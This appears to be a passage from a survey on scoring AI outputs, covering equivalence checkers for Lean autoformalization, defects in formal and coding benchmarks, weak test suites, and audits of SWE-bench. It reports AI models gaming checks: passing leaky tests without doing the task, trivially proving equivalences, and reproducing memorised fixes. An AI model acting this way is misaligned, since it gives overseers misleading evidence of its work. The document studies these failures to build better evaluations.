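Evaluators can narrow the question so that fewer answers are correct, as they can with other exact-match scores. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) turns a logic textbook into 327 translation tasks, each of which fixes the names and kinds of the things the model must define. Its checker tests whether Lean can turn the model's version into the reference by computing and unfolding definitions. For definitions and theorems, it also allows some automated proof. This makes scoring practical, but the model no longer chooses how to set up the theory, which is part of a translator's job.

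### Scoring similarity

Some evaluators give partial credit for resemblance. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words two texts share. GTED, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, compares the structure of the statements. It first has Lean write both in a standard form, then turns each into a tree with operations at the branching points and variables or numbers at the ends. The distance d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other, with variable renaming allowed for free. The similarity is

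1 − d / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

and the evaluator accepts translations above a chosen threshold.

Tree edit similarity can score a statement with a different meaning above an equivalent one. The tree for x + y = z has five nodes. If x, y and z are fixed quantities, changing it to y + x = z takes two edits, so the similarity is 0.6. Changing it to x − y = z takes one edit, so the similarity is 0.8, although only y + x = z means the same as the original. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GTED penalises the difference between x + y and y + x, and plan to add rewriting rules that need little computation for such cases.

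### Proving each statement from the other

If the reference and the translation mean the same thing, each should follow from the other. BEq, short for bidirectional extended definitional equivalence, tests this in Lean. It gives Lean one statement as a theorem without proof and looks for a proof of the other, using Lean's own search command and then a language model limited to eleven proof commands. Poiroux and colleagues replaced the model with fixed strategies that run on an ordinary processor, and called the result BEq+. To derive statement B from statement A, it works as follows:

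1. Run the search command on B. If it finds a proof that uses A, this direction succeeds.
2. Otherwise, try to match A's conclusion with B's, exactly or in part. It remains to show that B's assumptions imply A's, and general simplification commands attempt this.
3. Otherwise, derive A's conclusion as an intermediate fact and try to finish the proof of B from there.
4. Swap A and B and repeat. Accept the translation only if both directions succeed.

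Suppose the reference is the statement that x > 0 implies x + y > 0 for all whole numbers x and y, and the translation is the statement that b > 0 implies a + b > 0. A prover can derive the translation from the reference by substituting b for x and a for y, which gives b + a > 0, and then reordering the sum. It can derive the reference from the translation in the same way.

The table compares these scores with the experts' judgements in Liu and colleagues' test. The percentages are calculated from their counts. Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds for BLEU and GTED on the same data, so those two scores look somewhat better in the table than they would on new data.

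| Score | Recall, miniF2F | False accepts, miniF2F | Recall, ProofNet | False accepts, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Identical text | 11.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal by definition | 36.1% | 0% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| BEq | 46.7% | 1.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
| GTED | 58.2% | 10.8% | 63.3% | 22.7% |
| BLEU | 64.8% | 26.5% | 69.4% | 29.5% |

GTED accepted 9 wrong translations from miniF2F and 10 from ProofNet. Liu and colleagues do not list these, but they explain the three false accepts by the stricter scores. In one, the exercise was about the polynomial x⁴ + 4x³ + 6x² + 2x + 1, and the model wrote an undefined name, "wilsons_poly", instead. Lean treated the unknown name as a variable and filled in the right polynomial during the comparison, so the two statements came out equal. In another, the model wrote about any infinite set instead of the whole numbers,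 and Lean again filled in the special case. BEq's single false accept is debatable, because the translation, of a problem about marbles, had three unused variables that change nothing mathematically, but the experts marked it wrong.

Poiroux and colleagues tested BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, a larger collection of 3,752 human-labelled translations, 1,142 of them labelled correct. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%, which implies about 11 false accepts among the 2,610 wrong translations, or f = 0.4%. Recall fell from 62.5% on references under 115 characters to 29.6% on those over 165, probably because longer statements have more parts to match.

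BEq+ still ranks models well. Across 65 combinations of model and method, its scores had a correlation of 0.974 with accuracy as judged by people, compared with 0.655 for the compile rate. But it understates the differences between models. On the ProofNet test exercises, people found 12.0% of Llama 3 8B's translations correct and 45.1% of GPT-4o's, a gap of 33 points. BEq+ accepted 9.2% and 23.4%, a gap of 14 points.

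The references also have to be right. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 references (31.8%) in the Lean 4 versions then in use, and released a corrected set. *Sage* (2026), which describes a translation system, reports Lean proofs that the system's translations of 70 of 91 olympiad statements are equivalent to the human references. For 8 of the other 21, the problem was a defective or unfinished reference.

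In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) had models translate statements from other theorem provers into Lean. Of 322 compiled translations of miniF2F statements, 174 (54.0%) passed a version of BEq. If all 174 are correct, 54% is a lower bound on the share that are correct, because the proof search may have failed on other correct translations.

### Any two theorems are equivalent

A better prover would find more of the missing proofs, but it would also accept more wrong translations. "P implies Q" is true whenever Q is true, so a Lean proof of Q also proves "P implies Q" without using P. Any two theorems therefore imply each other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, give the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Yu and colleagues pair 1 + 1 = 2 with Fermat's Last Theorem, which now has a proof in Lean. Any two statements that Lean can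 refute are also equivalent.

If the prover is strong enough, an unrestricted equivalence test accepts every true translation of a true reference, even one with a different meaning. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions of the equivalence for 104 pairs that they had judged different in meaning. When the prompt asked only for a proof that compiles, the model succeeded on 43 to 45. A language model also wrote *Sage*'s 70 proofs, so some of them could prove the two statements separately instead of deriving each from the other, although proving an olympiad problem outright is usually harder than rewording it.

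BEq+ guards against this in its first step by checking that the proof mentions the other statement, but a proof can mention a statement without needing it. Poiroux and colleagues give an example in which the reference says that if a divides b among the Gaussian integers (numbers m + ni with m and n whole), then a divides b among the ordinary integers. The model wrote "if a divides b, then a divides b", which is trivial. To derive the reference from it, BEq+ matched the conclusions and then had to show that divisibility among the Gaussian integers implies ordinary divisibility. This is the reference theorem itself, which a simplification command proved from the library.

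Yu and colleagues tested BEq+ on ProofNetVerif with its own fixed strategies and with stronger provers. It accepted 2 of 2,236 wrong translations with the fixed strategies, 4 with an automated search tool called Aesop, and 16 (0.7%) with GPT-5.6 Luna. The rate probably stays low because many wrong translations are false or hard to prove. The risk is larger when wrong translations are easy theorems. Yu and colleagues also built 50 pairs of unrelated true statements, such as n × 1 = n for numbers and s = s for strings of text, and BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them.

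Restricting the proof search excludes these cases but also rejects faithful translations. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) criticizes BEq and BEq+ for this, and scores a translation against a set of auxiliary theorems instead of one fixed reference. In papers from October 2026, Li and Yu and their colleagues kept the reference but changed which proofs count.

### SemantEq: limiting the steps

Li and colleagues define two statements as equivalent if a chain of permitted steps leads from each to the other. There are four kinds of step:

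- **Logical rearrangement**, such as turning "A and B" into "B and A".
- **Rewriting** with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, such as replacing "n is even" with "2 divides n".
- **Change of variables**, which adds an unused variable or puts a particular expression in place of a variable.
- **Weakening**, such as dropping B from "A and B" or adding an assumption.

None of these steps proves anything new, so a chain cannot reach a theorem simply by proving it. The last two steps can lose content, so the definition requires a chain in each direction. Under this definition, a library theorem whose conditions have a separate proof could still connect two unrelated statements, so the programs add restrictions to prevent this.

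The program SemantEq-Eval searches for chains without a language model, then audits the proof that Lean checked. One audit reruns the proof without the other statement and discards the proof if it still works. Another rejects proofs that derive their conclusion from a contradiction in the assumptions. To test the audits, Li and colleagues built 50 wrong pairs from easily proved parts, for example by adding an extra true claim to a real statement. BEq+ accepted 44 of them. SemantEq-Eval accepted none, but it accepted 33 with its four audits switched off.

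On 1,303 test pairs from ProofNetVerif, with the original human labels, SemantEq-Eval had 100% precision and 51.4% recall, while BEq+ had 96.6% precision and 48.8% recall. Li and colleagues then reviewed the pairs labelled as equivalent and relabelled 102 of them as different. With the new labels, recall rose to 65.6% for SemantEq-Eval and 61.8% for BEq+, and BEq+ had 95.8% precision. The difference between the two is modest under either set of labels. More computing time hardly helped on a similar set, where nearly nine times as much added at most three pairs.

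SemantEq-ProofAudit, the other program, lets a language model write the proofs and accepts a proof only if it uses permitted steps, with a few recorded exceptions. With the best of four prompts, it accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%), compared with 266 for SemantEq-Eval and 245 for BEq+. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, but 88 of those were selected for relabelling because SemantEq's own programs had failed to accept them. Although people decided the final labels, this selection makes the lack of false acceptances weaker evidence than the results on the built pairs.

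A rejection by either program means only that no proof passed, so it is inconclusive. The audit can be more informative when it accepts only one direction, since this shows which statement is at least as strong.

### Structure-Aware Equivalence: comparing part by part

Yu and colleagues' checker, ACE, compares two statements part by part. It first pairs up their variables, which must have matching types and the same quantifier ("for all" or "there exists"). If both statements have assumptions, the combined assumptions of one must be equivalent to those of the other, and the conclusions must be equivalent without using the assumptions. If neither has assumptions, both must assert the same relation between equal quantities, though the sides may swap, as in a < b and b > a. If only one has assumptions, ACE treats the statements as not equivalent. Under these rules, 1 + 1 = 2 cannot match Fermat's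 Last Theorem, because it has no variables to pair with the theorem's.

The rules reject some faithful rewordings. For real numbers, a < b is equivalent to a + 1 < b + 1, but the rules reject the second as a version of the first because a is not equal to a + 1. They also reject "if not Q, then not P" as a version of "if P, then Q".

ACE returns "equivalent" when it proves the match, "inequivalent" when it rules out every way of pairing the parts, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A stronger prover settles more cases under the same rules. The table shows the share of pairs each checker accepted in ProofNetVerif and among the 50 unrelated pairs.

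| Checker | Faithful (787 pairs) | Wrong (2,236 pairs) | Unrelated theorems (50 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+, own strategies | 60.7% | 0.1% | 94–96% |
| BEq+ with GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 0.7% | 94–96% |
| ACE with Aesop | 56.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| ACE with GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

ACE labeled about 32% of the faithful pairs "inequivalent" and left 10% to 12% inconclusive, so an evaluator should not treat "inequivalent" as "wrong". In the last section, the share of refuted outputs gave an upper bound on the correct rate. That bound does not hold here because ACE refutes only its own strict kind of equivalence.

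The human labels are uncertain too. Yu and colleagues reread the 1,127 pairs labelled as equivalent and disagreed with 340 of the labels (30%). In one disputed pair, the reference states that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd natural number n, and the translation states it for every odd integer, including negative ones. The claims differ, but their proofs are nearly the same. The evaluator decides whether to accept such a translation, and the recall figures from the two papers depend on that decision.

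### Defects in the benchmarks themselves

The same translation errors affect the benchmarks that test provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited 13 released versions of five such benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in total. Their programs look for known hazards in Lean. Lean gives every operation a value, so 2/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers. When a program finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor is not zero, and reports the statement only if it cannot. Other programs search for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and axioms.

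The audit produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a person would have to check, but for 398 a program certified that the statement is unprovable, vacuous or otherwise unsound. Some of the 398 are repeats, because several of the 13 versions are copies of one another. Half of them (199) are axiom declarations in one benchmark, ProverBench, and a model could cite these axioms as if they were proved.

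One vacuous statement came from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word whose smallest period is N. The translator wrote that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean 0 is a period of every word. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, so a few lines prove the conclusion without any combinatorics.

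Another CombiBench problem was unprovable as translated. The task is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points is marked in red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The translation omitted the condition that the points are different, and if all 997 coincide, there is only one red point. In FormalMATH, a larger benchmark, one problem is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. The Lean version is false because 2 = 1² + 1, but no b gives 2. With ordinary subtraction, b = 1 gives 2, but Lean evaluates 1 − 4 as 0 for natural numbers, so b = 1 gives 5.

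Unprovable statements lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of them and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved 3 of the corrected statements and the other solved 2. Vacuous statements, citable axioms and dropped parts of a conclusion raise scores. For example, one olympiad problem asks for an inequality and its cases of equality, but the translation kept only the inequality. In the audit, pass rates were lower on the corrected version of ProofNet, which repairs many weakened statements, than on the original.

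Leaving part of the conclusion out of a formal statement makes the theorem easier to prove, while leaving out an assumption makes it harder to prove or false, as with the red points.

The two effects can cancel in a total score. Suppose 4% of a benchmark is trivially provable and 4% is unprovable. A prover that solves half of the sound problems scores 0.92 × 50% + 4% = 50%, the same as its rate on the sound problems. A prover that solves 90% of the sound problems scores 86.8%, and one that solves 10% scores 13.2%. The defects move both scores towards 50% and shrink the difference between them.

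Language models can help find defects of meaning that the programs miss, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were right. A surprisingly easy proof is another clue that a formal statement doesn't say what was meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an automated prover, solved a formal version of one of Paul Erdős's open problems that was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

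Some errors come from the proof checking. In Lean versions before 4.20, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

### Testing for vacuity

A prover can look for contradictory assumptions directly, as in the last section, but it misses the harder cases. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use a finished proof to find them. Their program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof has usually derived a contradiction from the assumptions. This test would flag the short proof of the problem about repeating words, because that proof never uses the conclusion. The program also flags statements that trivial proof commands can prove.

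The test found an error in Mei and Douglas's translation of a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros by increasing distance from the origin, but the Lean statement listed them by increasing real part. Some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first in such a list, and the Lean statement's assumptions contradict each other. Every language-model judge in the study had accepted the translation, and the proof compiled.

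The vacuity checks flagged 39 statements in three outside collections. Of these, 18 were already labelled incorrect in their collection or had a defect confirmed by experts. The other 21 were false alarms, so a person still has to read each flagged statement. Two of the collections had no finished proofs, so the program could try only the trivial commands on them. Passing the checks does not show that a statement is faithful, since a statement can be too weak without being vacuous.

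Mei and Douglas combine these checks with language-model judges and a program that evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. They tested the combination on 471 statements about special functions, some of them deliberately altered. Of the statements that passed every check, 95.2% were correct, compared with 84.3% of those accepted by a single GPT-5.5 judge. But the combination rejected 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for the single judge.

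## Running programs against test suites

Many different programs can solve the same task, so evaluators usually score code by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. Comparing its text with a reference program is a poor way to tell what the code does. Suppose the task is to add a list of numbers and the reference is `return sum(xs)`. The program `return sum(xs[1:])` differs by four characters and is wrong, because it skips the first number. A loop that adds the numbers one at a time is correct but shares almost no text with the reference.

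HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021, helped make scoring by execution standard. Each problem has several hand-written tests, and a program has to pass all of them. OpenAI's researchers also calculated BLEU, the word-overlap score, for programs their model had written, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python problems from the same year, works the same way with about three tests per problem. Many benchmarks for database queries also run the queries on a test database and compare the results.

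### When the pass rate is an upper bound

The share of programs that pass a test suite is an upper bound on the share that are correct only if every test accepts every correct program. Suites often include a test that rejects some correct programs, and they may also accept wrong ones, so the score can be too high or too low.

Suppose a model writes a function to find the median, the middle value of a list. The function sorts the list of n items and returns the item at position n/2, rounded down and counting from zero. This works when n is odd. When n is even, the median is the average of the two middle values, but the function returns the larger of them.

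| Input | Sorted | Function returns | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9, 4, 7, 1, 5 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

A suite with only the first two lists accepts this function, and so does any suite without a list of even length.

A test can also reject a correct program. This happens easily with a topological sort, which puts tasks in an order that respects rules about which must come first. If task A must come before B and C, then A, B, C and A, C, B are both correct, but a test that compares the output with a stored A, B, C rejects a program that prints A, C, B. Such a test applies exact match to the program's output instead of its code. Storing every correct order can be impractical, because ten tasks with no rules between them have 3,628,800 correct orders.

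### Custom checkers for problems with many answers

Contest organisers handle such problems with a custom checker, a program that reads the input and the contestant's output and checks whether the output is valid. For the topological sort, it confirms that the output lists every task exactly once and follows the ordering rules, so it can accept any correct order without a stored list of correct answers.

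A post-condition is a condition that a program's output must meet for a given input. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) distinguishes full post-conditions, which accept every correct output and no wrong one, from partial ones, which also accept some wrong outputs. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, a full post-condition requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. A partial one requires only that the result is in the list, so it accepts a function that returns the smallest number. Full post-conditions can be hard to write. Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 language models to write them for 40 tasks, along with conditions on the input, and no model got every task right.

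A test can violate the problem's own conditions on the input. If the input requires A to come before B and B before A, no order is valid, and a correct program may crash or print nonsense. Problem setters therefore write a validator, a program that checks whether an input is allowed. Even experts need one. The 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, included an incorrect test.

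DeepMind built the CodeContests dataset for AlphaCode. Contest sites keep most of their tests private, so DeepMind generated extra ones by altering existing inputs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, wrote validators for the dataset and found that only 67.1% of 1.18 million generated tests followed the rules of their problem. *CodeHacker* (2026), which describes a system for finding inputs that break wrong programs, gives a similar figure, 71.4%, for a sample of 2,000 problems.

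Wang and colleagues then measured how well each problem's test suite separates correct programs from incorrect ones. They used 1.72 million programs that people submitted to contests, each judged correct or incorrect, and sampled up to 100 of each kind for each of 10,166 problems. For every suite, they calculated the share of correct programs it accepts, which is checker recall s, and the share of incorrect programs it rejects, which is 1 − f.

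In CodeContests, over 4,000 test suites rejected at least 90% of the incorrect programs but accepted at most 10% of the correct ones, so even a perfect model would fail most of these problems. Wang and colleagues found that the main causes were invalid inputs and the lack of custom checkers for problems with many correct answers.

One system replaced the test suites with three kinds of program, all written by a language model. A generator produces inputs, a validator discards the invalid ones, and a checker judges outputs where several are correct. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a similar system, in which the validator prevents correct programs from being wrongly rejected and the generator's varied inputs reduce the number of incorrect programs accepted. A generator can also produce inputs too large for a language model to write out, such as a graph with a million points, which help to catch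 programs that are correct but too slow.

The smallest new suites average 25 tests per problem, compared with 101 in the original. Even so, they accept at least 90% of correct programs and reject at least 90% of incorrect ones on over 80% more problems than the original suites do. New suites with 98 tests per problem meet that standard on almost twice as many problems as the original.

Custom checkers need testing too. *CodeHacker* improved the checkers it used because weak ones gave false verdicts. The simplest test is to run a checker on outputs already known to be correct or wrong.

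*AetherCode* (2025), a contest benchmark whose tests combine automatic generation with expert work, reports that its suites accept all the correct programs its developers collected and reject all the incorrect ones. These rates apply only to the collected programs. If a suite rejects all 300 wrong programs it is tested on, its true false-accept rate could still be about 1%, and a new model may make mistakes that none of the 300 contain.

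### Wrong programs that pass

In 2023 the EvalPlus project enlarged HumanEval's test suites about 80-fold, mostly by recombining and altering existing inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that the larger suites lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. The extra tests contain errors, so a program that fails the larger suite may still be correct.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often MBPP's original tests accept incorrect programs. The original suites average 3.1 tests per problem, and the EvalPlus project's extended version, MBPP+, adds an average of 105.4. Of the sampled programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. This figure estimates 100% minus the original tests' precision, which is the share of accepted programs that are correct. The estimate would be accurate only if the extra tests always judged programs correctly.

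Zhang next trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the original tests as the reward, and collected the 2,821 programs that passed those tests but failed the extra ones. An audit of all of them under written rules found that 1,342 (47.6%) were truly wrong. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the programs cluster on a few problems. The other programs had failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an input the problem rules out, accepted only one convention, or hit a time or memory limit. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as the audit found more of these defects. For two other small models, the share of truly wrong programs was 45.4% and 62.8%.

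The errors were concentrated on certain problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each problem and flagged the problems where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the accepted programs on flagged problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. An evaluator can use the same comparison, which takes little compute, to decide which problems need better tests.

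People can also read a sample of the programs that passed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that 6.5% of a sample of 101 passing programs were wrong on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that uses problems and tests from programming contests. On a debugging task built from the same problems, reviewers found 4 wrong programs among the 216 that passed but differed from the reference (1.85%). The paper suggests that the rate is lower for debugging because the model starts from a nearly correct program and has less room to make new mistakes.

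A model can write, or learn to write, programs that pass known tests without doing the task. A test suite's error rate measured on honest attempts does not apply to these programs.

### Coverage and mutation testing

Developers often judge a test suite by how much of the code it exercises, which they can measure without any wrong programs to try it on. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach, where an "if" has two outcomes, true and false. Mutation testing creates many slightly changed versions of the program, called mutants, and measures the share that give a different result on at least one test.

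A suite can score well on all these measures and still miss a serious mistake. The faulty median function has no branches, so testing it on a single list runs all of its code. A suite containing the list 9, 4, 7, 1, 5 also catches a mutant that changes n/2 to n/3, because the mutant returns 4 instead of 5. But the suite can still miss the function's actual fault, which is that it has no code for lists of even length, because coverage cannot show that code is missing.

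In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tested these measures on code from five language models. They collected 73,785 faulty programs, removed the 43,272 that almost any test would expose, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task, which left 6,066. They then built small test suites by adding random tests from a large pool until each suite had as much coverage as the whole pool.

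| Suites chosen for | Faults that changed some output |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation testing | 32.2% |

Even the suites with the best branch coverage missed more than 60% of the faults. These rates are for deliberately hard cases, and Hamidi and colleagues note that most faults in the models' code were easy to catch.

### Why adding tests can hurt

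A program passes only if every test accepts it, so adding a test can make a passing program fail but not the reverse. For a fixed set of programs, the false-accept rate f and checker recall s can therefore only fall or stay the same.

Suppose that extra tests for a contest problem cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 20% to 3%, but also cut the share of correct programs accepted from 100% to 80%. The table shows the scores that different models would get with and without the extra tests. Each score is A = sp + f(1 − p), where p is the share of the model's programs that are correct, s is the share of correct programs accepted, and f is the share of wrong programs accepted.

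| Correct rate, p | Score with the original tests | Score with the extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 41.5% |
| 90% | 92.0% | 72.3% |

The larger suite gives a much better estimate for the weak model but a much worse one for the strong model. As models improve, a suite that was good enough for early models may need different repairs, with more attention to tests that reject correct programs.

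Wrong reference solutions become more harmful as test suites grow. Evaluators usually get a new test's expected output by running the reference on its input, so any mistake the reference makes there ends up in the test. A suite of a hundred tests is more likely than a suite of three to include a case that the reference gets wrong. The errors in 11% of HumanEval's references could therefore do more harm in a larger suite unless someone corrects them first.

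One safeguard is to keep a new test only if several correct programs by different people give the same output on it, as Chambon, Zheng and colleagues did in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026). This removes tests that rely on one person's mistake, but also tests on which correct programs can disagree, so a problem with many answers still needs a custom checker. When a trusted program fails a new test, it can be hard to tell whether the test is invalid, the program was never correct, or the problem is unsuitable. After filtering for all three, Chambon and colleagues kept 2,723 of 12,275 problems.

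Time limits can also reject correct programs. Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on busy machines that were also training their model. A program's speed ranking against human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average, which suggests a program near the time limit could pass on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators can avoid most of these errors by running each program in isolation on a separate machine and setting generous limits.

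### Tests that language models write

Writing good tests takes people a long time, so evaluators increasingly ask language models to do it. A test consists of an input and a statement of the correct result, and models are much better at writing the input. In Hamidi and colleagues' experiment, the inputs in model-written test suites made about a third of the faulty programs give a wrong output, but the suites flagged only about 1–2% of the faults.

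Models tend to write tests that check what the code does instead of what it should do. If a median function returns 3 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2, a model that sees the code may write a test that expects 3 instead of the correct 2.5. When Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and gave the models only the task description and the inputs, fault detection improved by about 6.6% on average, but most of the hard faults still went undetected.

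Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, run a program on multiple inputs and have a language model judge whether each output is right. The model is shown the task description, the input and the output, but not the code, and it doesn't have to produce the expected result itself. The program's score is the share of inputs for which the model approves the output. In one example, a program had to name the winner of a coin game. A model shown the code approved it and gave Bob as the winner for one input, but a model shown that input and output without the code identified Alice, who moves first, as the rightful winner. Across two datasets, the method's verdicts correlated with the truth up to 39% more strongly than those of a model that simply read the code.

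Evaluators have to run model-written tests on correct programs as well as faulty ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this with 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches, which are proposed changes to existing code. A set of tests succeeds on a task only if it fails on the original faulty code, accepts the correct patches and rejects the incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* evaluated 12 coding agents and found weaknesses that did not show when it checked only whether the tests accepted the reference patch. A test that relies on a detail copied from the reference patch can accept that patch but will reject correct patches that lack the detail.

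### Fixing bugs in real software

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch. The evaluator runs two sets of hidden tests from the project. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a proper fix, and the other checks that the patch has not broken existing behavior.

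Developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may depend on choices the issue doesn't mention. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that looked fair, which became SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

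OpenAI gave two reasons, and one was that the tests still reject correct patches. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six reviewers for each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

- **Narrow tests** (35.5%) require details of the implementation that the issue does not give. In a task from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a patch that fixes the problem with a function of another name fails.
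- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check behaviour that the issue does not ask for. One task from the SymPy project describes a single bug, but the original developer had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.
- **Other problems** account for the remaining 5.1%.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the evidence on how well tests assess patches, points out that OpenAI chose tasks a model had often failed, which are more likely to have unfair tests. If the audit is right, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, have serious problems, plus any among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

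OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the issue, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. On an unfair test, a model that has memorized the original fix can therefore pass where a better programmer without that knowledge would fail.

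### Patches that pass but are wrong

Other studies examined patches that had passed the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated new tests that distinguish a model's patch from the developers' own. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ACE, strengthened the test suites for half of SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for code that the old tests never ran, and had a model write plausible but wrong patches to find further gaps. They then ran the new suites on patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents.

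For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three software projects whether they would add each of 296 patches by AI models to their project. The maintainers did not know who had written the patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval would get 50%.

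| How the study judged passing patches | Share turned down | Why a patch turned down may be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tests that compare it with the developers' patch | 29.6% | The issue may allow several behaviours |
| Stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* | 19.8% | Some new tests may be too strict |
| Maintainers, after METR's adjustment | about half | The code may work but be badly written |

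The stronger tests lowered the best agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2% and moved it from first place to fifth, so weak tests had affected the ranking as well as the scores. *SWE-ABS* also reports that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. These tests were revised or removed before the results were published. If others remain, the true share of wrong patches is below the reported 19.8%. The extra MBPP tests led to the same kind of overestimate.

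The maintainers defined correctness differently from the tests. They rejected some patches for failing to fix the issue or breaking other code, and others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. For an evaluator interested only in working code, the style rejections are not false accepts by the tests. METR's adjusted approval rates, which averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, are a closer measure of how much usable work a model does. METR cautions that each model had only one attempt and no feedback, which human developers normally get. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

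METR also looked for correct patches that the tests had rejected, and found one among the 27 issues covered by the 31 failing patches. OpenAI's audit examined whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch. The two results can both be right even though they seem to conflict, because a patch can be wrong on a task with unfair tests. METR's sample is also small, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate from near zero to about 19%.

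### Audits of the replacement

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task. The agents and researchers found 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

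Some defects make a task too hard, such as overly strict tests or instructions that omit a requirement. Others make it too easy because the tests check too little. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Models must already be passing some of the broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 of the 731 tasks, but at most 531 are sound by OpenAI's lower count of broken tasks, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken ones.

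*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tries to repair the tasks instead of abandoning them. An automatic audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and a later round, which compared the instructions with the tests and examined failed attempts, flagged 200. Engineers rewrote instructions and tests to make them agree. A repaired task returns to the benchmark only after a person or model implements the new instructions without seeing the reference solution, and the result passes the hidden tests. This checks that the tests accept a correct program other than the reference. About 700 tasks remain, and editing could not fix the other 30 or so.

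### Rebuilding whole programs

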